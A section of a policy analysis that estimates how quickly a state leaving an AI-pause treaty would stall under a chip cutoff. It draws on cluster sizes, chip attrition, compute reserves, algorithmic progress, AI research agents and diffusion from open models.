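For a state with no chip industry, the outcome depends on the size of its clusters and who can operate them. The largest known clusters differ greatly in size. Most of the figures below come from plans that companies and governments announced in 2025. All the figures assume that one Blackwell equals 2.5 H100e and that utilisation is 30%.

| Cluster | Owner or builder | Operator | H100e | Time to match Grok 4's training run |
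|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, at 1 gigawatt | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | 900,000 | 3 weeks |
| Humain's first approved chips, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | 88,000 | 7 months |
| Loughton, United Kingdom | Nscale | Nscale, for Microsoft | 58,000 | 11 months |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | Public funding | University of Bristol | 5,400 | 10 years |
| Mistral Compute, first phase, France | Mistral | Mistral | 45,000 | 14 months |
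| IndiaAI pool, India | Several cloud companies | The same companies | About 38,000 | 17 months, if it worked as one cluster |

American licence conditions are strictest in the Gulf. Under the rules in force at the end of 2025, exporters generally needed a licence to send AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia, but not to the United Kingdom, France or India. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Microsoft has separate licences for its own data centres in the UAE, for the equivalent of 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100s, or about 26,000 H100e. A company that broke its licence conditions would risk losing future shipments, but not the chips it had already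 installed.

**The UAE** would have the most chips to seize. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) describes Stargate UAE as a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI, eventually meant to reach 5 gigawatts. If the UAE left the treaty, OpenAI and Oracle would presumably lock it out of the servers. But Emirati researchers have trained large models, including the Falcon series, and could probably get the Nvidia servers working again. If they had half the chips at a 1-gigawatt site running within a few months, the UAE could then match Grok 4's training run in about six weeks.

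However, the site would be hard to protect. During its war with the United States and Israel in 2026, Iran struck Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. A coalition willing to use force could also attack this site, and would only have to hit one place.

**Saudi Arabia** has fewer approved chips, but Humain owns them and would find it easier to keep them running. Its larger planned sites would be less secure. In November 2025, Humain agreed to build xAI a 500-megawatt data centre that could hold around 450,000 H100e. Seizing that site would be much like seizing Stargate UAE.

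**The United Kingdom** could easily keep Isambard-AI running, because a British university operates its 5,448 Nvidia chips. In about a week, Isambard-AI would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, but it is far too small for a frontier run. Nscale, a British company, announced the much larger Loughton cluster with Microsoft in September 2025, but the two companies would probably disagree about which government to obey. Britain's main strength is its researchers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it trains its models on Google's TPUs, most of which are abroad.

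**France** may be the best placed of the five to keep running the chips it has. In June 2025, the French developer Mistral, which trains its own models, announced a site south of Paris with 18,000 Blackwell chips in its first phase. Because Mistral is French, the state wouldn't need a foreign operator to hand over the passwords. France also has a supercomputer maker, Eviden, whose engineers could repair servers. Its open borders with other EU countries would make smuggling easier than it is for an island or a Gulf state.

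**India**'s AI chips are scattered. A government programme gives Indian developers subsidised access to about 38,000 AI chips, but several cloud companies own them, and the chips are of many different models. The largest block India could use for one training run might be only a few thousand chips. Sarvam, an Indian developer, received access to 4,096 H100s, which would take about 13 years to match Grok 4's training compute. Google and Microsoft are planning much bigger sites in India, but Google's would probably rely heavily on TPUs, which India would struggle to restart.

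These states could replace broken chips only by smuggling. For most of them, though, the more immediate problem would be having too few chips in one place.

### Economic exposure is a poor guide to endurance

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate does not measure how much sooner China would have to end a sprint.

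Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose that for every $100 of cars, a carmaker buys $1 of chips and $10 of electronics, and that chips make up 20% of the cost of the electronics. The $100 of cars then depends on $3 of chips, two-thirds of them hidden inside other parts. Economists do this for all industries at once:

total output needed = (I − A)^(−1) × final demand

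Here *A* is the table of purchases per dollar of output, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. An analyst can remove a supplier and calculate how much production depends on it. Epoch AI modelled a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of economies.

China's higher exposure is probably due largely to what it makes. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD working paper that uses similar tables, finds that Asian economies depend on chips mainly through electronics, while the United States depends on them through vehicles and machinery. China assembles a large share of the world's phones and computers, and the factories that make them have to stop if they can't get chips.

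A training run can continue on the chips already installed, so a government could let phone factories close and keep its data centres open. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, but it can't yet make new accelerators with its own HBM, as China can. If the United States got no new chips and lost 9% of its stock a year, it would still have about 9 million H100e after ten years, nearly three times what China had in mid-2026.

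Economic exposure affects a government's willingness to keep training more than its ability to do so. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of its output. A state facing a fraction of that loss might return to the treaty while its data centres were still working.

### What the Hormuz crisis showed about chipmaking

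The war in Iran was a partial test of how chip factories cope when supplies stop. From early March 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, fell to almost nothing. This cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and around a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

In April, Epoch AI expected chip production to continue. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its factories. Chipmakers could also outbid other buyers for helium. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* reported that South Korea had enough helium to last until June, roughly three months after the strait closed. Scientific American noted that chipmakers used to keep only days of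 stock but began stockpiling after pandemic shortages. Long-term contracts and recycling gave them more time, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026).

In May a personal blog, stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026), reported that TSMC and SK Hynix had told investors their supplies had held. This is thin evidence because it consists of company statements, and nobody has published measurements that show or rule out a fall in chip output.

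The crisis was also an easier test than a cutoff would be, because chipmakers could still get helium by paying more, whereas a coalition would refuse to sell at any price. How long the stocks lasted is more useful evidence. South Korea's three months of helium matches the low end of the 3 to 12 months guessed earlier for Chinese photoresist, which suggests that an unprepared chipmaker would be near the bottom of that range. A helium shortage would be little threat to the United States if it withdrew, since it produces about a third of the world's supply. South Korea would be more vulnerable, because SK Hynix and Samsung turned to American helium when Qatar's stopped.

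### The states side by side

The table assumes a full cutoff at the end of 2026, with no smuggling and no large stockpile. The production figures for Taiwan and China are rough. "First to run short" means the first shortage that would limit AI training or the production of new AI chips.

| State | Stages held at home | New supply after the cutoff | First to run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design, software, advanced logic, many machines, some packaging | Almost no leading chips before about 2028 | HBM |
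| China | Design, logic, packaging, early HBM | About 600,000 H100e in the first year, then probably falling | Photoresist |
| Taiwan | Advanced logic, packaging, Micron's HBM | Perhaps 3 million H100e a year at first | HBM, then photoresist |
| South Korea | HBM, some advanced logic and packaging | Some complete chips; number unknown | Packaging capacity |
| Japan | Materials, machines, some HBM | None until a large advanced logic factory opens | Logic dies |
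| Netherlands | Lithography, deposition and packaging machines | None | Accelerators |
| UAE | None | None | Foreign operators and their software |
| Saudi Arabia | None | None | Foreign operators at the largest planned sites |
| United Kingdom | Some chip design | None | Accelerators in one large cluster |
| France | Server building | None | Replacement accelerators |
| India | Some chip design | None | Accelerators in one large cluster |

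## Working out when capability gains would stall

The estimates of attrition, home production and leakage fit into one equation, which an analyst applies once for each year after the cutoff:

next year's stock = (1 − f) × this year's stock + new production + leakage

As before, *f* is the share of chips that fail beyond repair each year. If *f* is 3%, a state with a million H100e, no factories and 100,000 smuggled H100e a year would have 1.07 million H100e a year later.

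The stock stops changing when the chips gained each year equal the chips lost, so steady production of P chips a year sustains a stock of P ÷ f, where f is the fraction lost each year. Factories that make 230,000 H100e a year would sustain about 2.6 million at 9% attrition, or 7.7 million at 3%. Reaching those levels would take a long time, though. At 9% attrition, a state that started with a million H100e and made 230,000 a year would have only about 1.4 million after three years. In a short sprint, the starting stock matters much more than the level the factories could eventually sustain.

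The table applies the equation to three kinds of state. The importer has 100,000 H100e and smuggles in 10,000 chips a year, the equivalent of one smuggling scheme. The other two start with roughly what China and the United States had in mid-2026 and smuggle in 100,000 a year. The China-like state's factories run normally for a year, then their output halves every year.

| Case | Stock at cutoff | New production in years 1, 2 and 3 | Stock after three years, 3% attrition | Stock after three years, 9% attrition |
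|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | 100,000 | None | 120,000 | 103,000 |
| China-like state | 3 million | 600,000; 300,000; 150,000 | 4.0 million | 3.5 million |
| US-like state | 23 million | None | 21.3 million | 17.6 million |

The US-like row leaves out any complete accelerators that American factories produce from about 2028. Even so, none of the three stocks changes by more than about a third in three years, so the date of a stall depends mostly on how much more a state can get out of a roughly constant number of chips.

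### The reserve in a fixed stock

Developers rarely use all their chips for one training run or train for as long as they could. Suppose a developer normally uses 20% of its chips for its largest run, which lasts 100 days. If it used 40% for 400 days instead, the run would get 2 × 4 = 8 times as much compute without any new chips.

The compute used in the largest runs was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, according to Epoch AI, although there is little data on closed models after early 2025. At a factor of 4.5 a year, eightfold growth takes ln 8 ÷ ln 4.5 = 1.38 years. The state could therefore keep up with the earlier trend for about 17 months.

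Moving the chips would be quick. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use AI, describes what happened after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August because of security concerns. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, and researchers moved about 85% of the freed chips to other models. This happened inside one company and covered only one type of training. A government that wanted to use Alibaba's chips for another company's training run would need longer.

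The state can do this only once. A developer that already gives 40% of its chips to one run can increase that share at most 2.5-fold, and lengthening the run fourfold again would make it last more than four years.

Without new chips, a developer can give its main training run more chips only by taking them from experiments or users. If serving users takes 50% of the chips and the main run takes 20%, experiments get the other 30%. Doubling the run's share to 40% while keeping the users' share the same would cut experiments to 10%. Taking the chips from users instead would spare the experiments but reduce the developer's revenue.

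A long run has another drawback, which is that it mostly uses the methods its engineers had when it began. If methods improve g-fold a year, the value of a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date is proportional to:

L × g^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. If methods improve threefold a year, the best length is about 11 months. A 400-day run would be worth only 1.6 times as much as a 100-day run that started later and finished on the same day. The eightfold reserve would shrink to about 3.2-fold, or nine months of the earlier trend. If methods improved only 1.7-fold a year, the reserve would be worth about 13 months. Engineers can change some methods partway through a run, so the loss is probably a little smaller.

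Training text shouldn't run out at this scale. Developers usually split extra compute about evenly between a bigger model and more data, so a run with eight times the compute needs about 2.8 times as much text. Leading models used around 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of words) in early 2025, out of an estimated 300 trillion in existence, according to figures in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). But much of the remaining text may be of poor quality.

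In an open race the rivals have the same reserve, and could use it at the same time as they add chips.

### Better methods on the same chips

After the reserve is gone, most further gains have to come from better methods. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain. This is at the low end of the published estimates, which go up to 60-fold according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The estimates probably vary so much largely because they measure different things, such as the resources needed to train from scratch or to match a particular test score.

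Analysts often multiply actual compute by the improvement in methods to get "effective compute". If frontier developers' compute grows 4.5-fold a year and their methods improve 3-fold, their effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. If a cutoff stops the growth in chips but methods keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 3-fold a year.

That sounds like a collapse, but capability tends to rise by similar steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor. The right comparison is therefore between logarithms:

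ln 3 ÷ ln 13.5 ≈ 42%

On this reasoning, the state would keep improving at 42% of its former pace. For scale, the top score on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Pace on a constant stock, compared with before | Index points a year |
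|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (half the low estimate, on a logarithmic scale) | 21% | 3 |
| 3-fold (low estimate) | 42% | 6 |
| 60-fold (high estimate) | 73% | 10 |

The conversion to points is rough because it assumes that the state was improving as fast as the frontier before the cutoff, and that the index responds to chips and methods in the same way. Still, the gains in the middle row are about as fast as those of non-reasoning models, which had not stalled.

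Methods may not keep improving at that rate if compute stops growing. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" if the growth of frontier compute slows around 2029, because companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. But it is describing companies that keep buying chips at a constant rate, and those chips would also keep getting better. A withdrawing state could not buy more chips or replace its existing ones with better ones.

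A state that can't scale up could well improve its training methods more slowly than the historical estimates suggest, because it would miss the gains that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The individual innovations they tested or found in other studies explained less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models get bigger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

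On the other hand, developers have already found a new source of gains when an old one seemed to be running out. In early 2025, Caputo described reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest big runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Caputo argued that reasoning models could keep capabilities rising anyway, and the faster rise in Epoch AI's index supports this argument. However, reasoning models need more computing power for each answer, so with a fixed stock of chips, longer reasoning leaves less computing power for training.

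### Can AI agents replace the missing chips?

AI agents that do research might speed up improvements in methods even though the chips stay the same. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A state with a good enough model could therefore run a very large number of AI researchers. Barnett warns that they could improve methods rapidly through inference alone.

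How much a chip shortage slows progress depends on how far research labour can replace experiments. The shortage would hardly matter if ten times as many researchers could find better methods by thinking harder about the experiments they already run. But if every promising idea needs a big test, the extra researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

The evidence doesn't settle whether researchers and compute can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from ten years of data on four AI developers. The two could replace each other in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the ever larger experiments needed to test ideas at the frontier. The data came from human researchers, and four companies are too few to show which version is right.

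OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had grown a lot over the same period, so the increase doesn't show that agents can make up for a lack of chips. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

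The agents are also better at some jobs than others. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), showed mixed results. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks of writing complex code for running models. In the September data, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

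Even a full record of faster progress would be hard to interpret. METR (2026), a group that tests AI agents, notes that estimating how much progress AI research agents caused also requires estimating how much human researchers and training compute contributed. The agents' effect becomes visible only after the better model exists, so a coalition that waited for proof that a withdrawing state's agents were speeding up its research would get that proof late.

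Running agents also takes chips. In August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November the highest bills had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. This use has been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Two doublings would take the August median above $2,400.

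Suppose a withdrawing state has 2,000 researchers who each use $2,400 of agent time a day, and an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent. Their agents would use up to 67,000 H100e around the clock, only about 5% of the 1.3 million H100e that China could have put into a sprint at the end of 2025. Four more doublings in agent use would raise that share to more than 80%. The real figures would be lower because list prices include profit, but agent use still couldn't keep doubling for long on a constant stock of chips. Before agents took up the whole stock, the state would have to choose between more agents and more experiments for them to run.

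*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, makes it possible to quantify the disagreement. In the model, the pace of progress equals research productivity times the square root of the compute researchers use, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. Productivity rises tenfold as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field.

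When compute doubles every six months, Gan's model takes 18 months to get from the first of these levels to the second. Freezing compute at the start stretches this to about 32 months. If AI also failed to make research more productive, it would take 81 months. The last two figures apply Gan's equations to a case the paper doesn't consider, and Gan assumes both the square root and the tenfold rise rather than measuring them. Even so, the figures suggest that a cutoff might hardly slow a state that leaves a treaty with AI that can already do most research, while a state that leaves earlier could be stuck for years.

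### What the state could learn from others

Chinese models have stayed surprisingly close to the frontier, given how few chips China has. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with openly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), was 93 days behind the best public closed model. This gap is the time since a closed model first matched Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. It had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

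Other measurements are similar. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites an Epoch AI figure of four months.

These lags could be underestimates. Raschka counts only public models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Test scores can also mislead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests to judge models from every period, since each test reflects what mattered when it was written. Six months may be a more realistic lag for China than three.

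Even six months is much less than the difference in chips would imply. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, China's sevenfold disadvantage to the United States amounts to about 15 or 16 months. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap by renting chips abroad, concentrating their own on a few models, and using published methods and American models' answers. Nobody has measured how much each of these helped, but diffusion probably helped a lot.

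A cutoff would affect diffusion differently in each kind of state.

**An importer** has the most to gain from open models. It could download one that was a few months behind the frontier and run it without training anything. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they would fit on one hard drive. An importer with 100,000 H100e could fine-tune such a model, but it would struggle to train a better one from scratch. Its progress would therefore largely stop when other countries stopped releasing new open models.

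**A China-like state** would gain little from foreign weights, because its own open models are about three months ahead of American open models. It would have to learn from papers, recruits, spying and whatever distillation was still possible.

**A US-like state** is ahead already, so there is much less for it to learn from anyone else.

The treaty would also reduce diffusion. Barnett describes a regime, based on the proposal by Scher and colleagues, that would restrict both large training runs and research into more capable AI. If members obeyed, they would have few new methods to publish. The state could still learn methods that members had discovered before the pause and kept secret.

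### How long would it take to catch up with a paused rival?

Gan's model also covers a follower that tries to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower makes *a* units of progress a month through its own research. It also learns from the leader, and closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. Its total speed is therefore:

speed = a + δG

At first the gap is wide and the follower learns quickly. As it draws closer there is less left to learn, and eventually it has to rely almost entirely on its own research. If *a* stays constant, it catches up after:

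T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

Gan assumes the follower starts six months behind, meaning it would need six months at its initial speed to cover the gap. The paper also assumes the follower would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. Together they imply that δ is about 13% a month and that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress.

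If diffusion ended on the day of the cutoff, the follower would have only its own research and would take G/a, or about 29 months, to catch up. This estimate adapts Gan's model, which describes a state that secretly breaks a pause. The 12-month figure applies while the state's rival hasn't yet noticed or responded. A state that withdraws openly would give its rivals a reason to respond at once.

The 29-month figure is also very sensitive to the assumed lag. Gan considers lags of four, six and eight months and keeps the 12-month catch-up time for all three:

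| Lag at the start | Diffusion's share of initial progress | Catch-up with diffusion | Catch-up without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 12 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 12 months | 29 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 12 months | 19 months |

The follower with the shortest lag takes longest without diffusion because the catch-up time is fixed at 12 months. If a follower needs a year to close a four-month gap, its own research must be very slow. With the three-month lag in Raschka's data and diffusion's share at 80%, catching up would take about 6 months with diffusion and 15 without.

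Gan's full calibration is more realistic because the follower's research speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. A cutoff would stop the growth in compute, which the same equations can represent by holding it constant:

| | Diffusion continues | Diffusion ends |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's compute keeps growing | 12 months | 20 months |
| Follower's compute stays constant | 15 months | 39 months |

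Only the 12-month figure is Gan's. Stopping the growth in compute adds three months, while ending diffusion adds eight. Doing both adds 27, because a follower that can't learn from others depends entirely on its own research and has no new chips to speed that research up. Diffusion also has the larger effect in Gan's own tests, where halving its rate adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3.

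At least on these assumptions, protecting its own AI developers against spying and distillation would therefore help a coalition more than stopping every chip. This ranking could change for a follower with more computing power. In another of Gan's cases, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months without any diffusion.

### Which assumption moves the date most

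To compare the assumptions, an analyst can change one at a time and see how much the state's effective compute differs after three years:

| What changes | From | To | Difference in effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition, US-like state | 9% a year | 3% a year | 1.2-fold |
| Home production, China-like state | Stops after six months | Holds steady | 1.4-fold |
| Leakage, state with 1 million H100e | 2% a year | 35% a year | 2-fold |
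| The reserve | Unused | Used | 3-fold to 8-fold |
| Improvement in methods | 1.7-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 5-fold |
| Improvement in methods | 3-fold a year | 60-fold a year | 8,000-fold |

The rate at which methods improve on a constant stock of chips matters far more than any other factor. The 60-fold figure is very unlikely for an isolated state, but even the difference between 1.7-fold and 3-fold has a larger effect than the full range of leakage. A state that is behind gets much of its improvement from methods that spread from elsewhere, which the coalition can do something to limit. At the frontier, the rate depends on whether AI agents can do research without ever larger experiments.

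The date of an absolute stall also depends on what counts as a useful pace. If a China-like state's methods improve 1.7-fold to 3-fold a year, the reserve would keep its training runs growing at roughly the old rate for about 9 to 17 months after the cutoff. The state would then improve at about 20 to 45% of its former pace. That counts as a stall if the threshold is half the old pace, but if the threshold is a tenth, the state wouldn't stall within three years.

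Gan's formula gives a similar answer for a follower that relies on diffusion. While the leader stands still, the follower's rate of progress halves about every five months because it has less left to learn. By the time it catches up, it is progressing at a fifth of its original rate. A coalition might take that slowdown as evidence that the cutoff had worked when the state was about to take the lead.

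### If rivals stay paused, or resume

If the other members stay paused, the state that left does not stall relative to them. If it started behind, the cutoff affects only how long it takes to pass them, which could be from one year to more than three on Gan's assumptions.

If the rivals resume at their old pace on the day of the cutoff and diffusion ends, the state makes about a fifth as much progress as they do. Its lag grows by almost ten months each year, so a six-month lag becomes nearly 16 months after one year. If diffusion continues, the lag stays at about six months. Everyone is then racing again, and the state is improving almost as fast as the leaders, which might be the worst outcome for a coalition that fears any very capable AI.

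Waiting to resume development hurts the coalition mainly if diffusion continues. In the constant-speed version of the model, a follower that can still learn from the leader closes about 70% of the gap in the first six months, compared with 20% without diffusion. Good security at the leading developers would therefore give the coalition more time to negotiate before it had to decide whether to restart its own development.

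The rivals might not need to race at full speed. Gan calculates that the leader stays ahead if it puts a little under 1% of its compute into research on more capable AI, because the follower's research is much slower. But that would leave the leader very little time to respond to a surprise, and even 1% might break the treaty's rules.

Losing the lead wouldn't necessarily be permanent either. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower races from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader restarts on schedule and, less than four months later, still becomes the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. It can do this because its compute kept growing throughout the pause. Under a treaty that capped chip production, the leader wouldn't have that extra compute.
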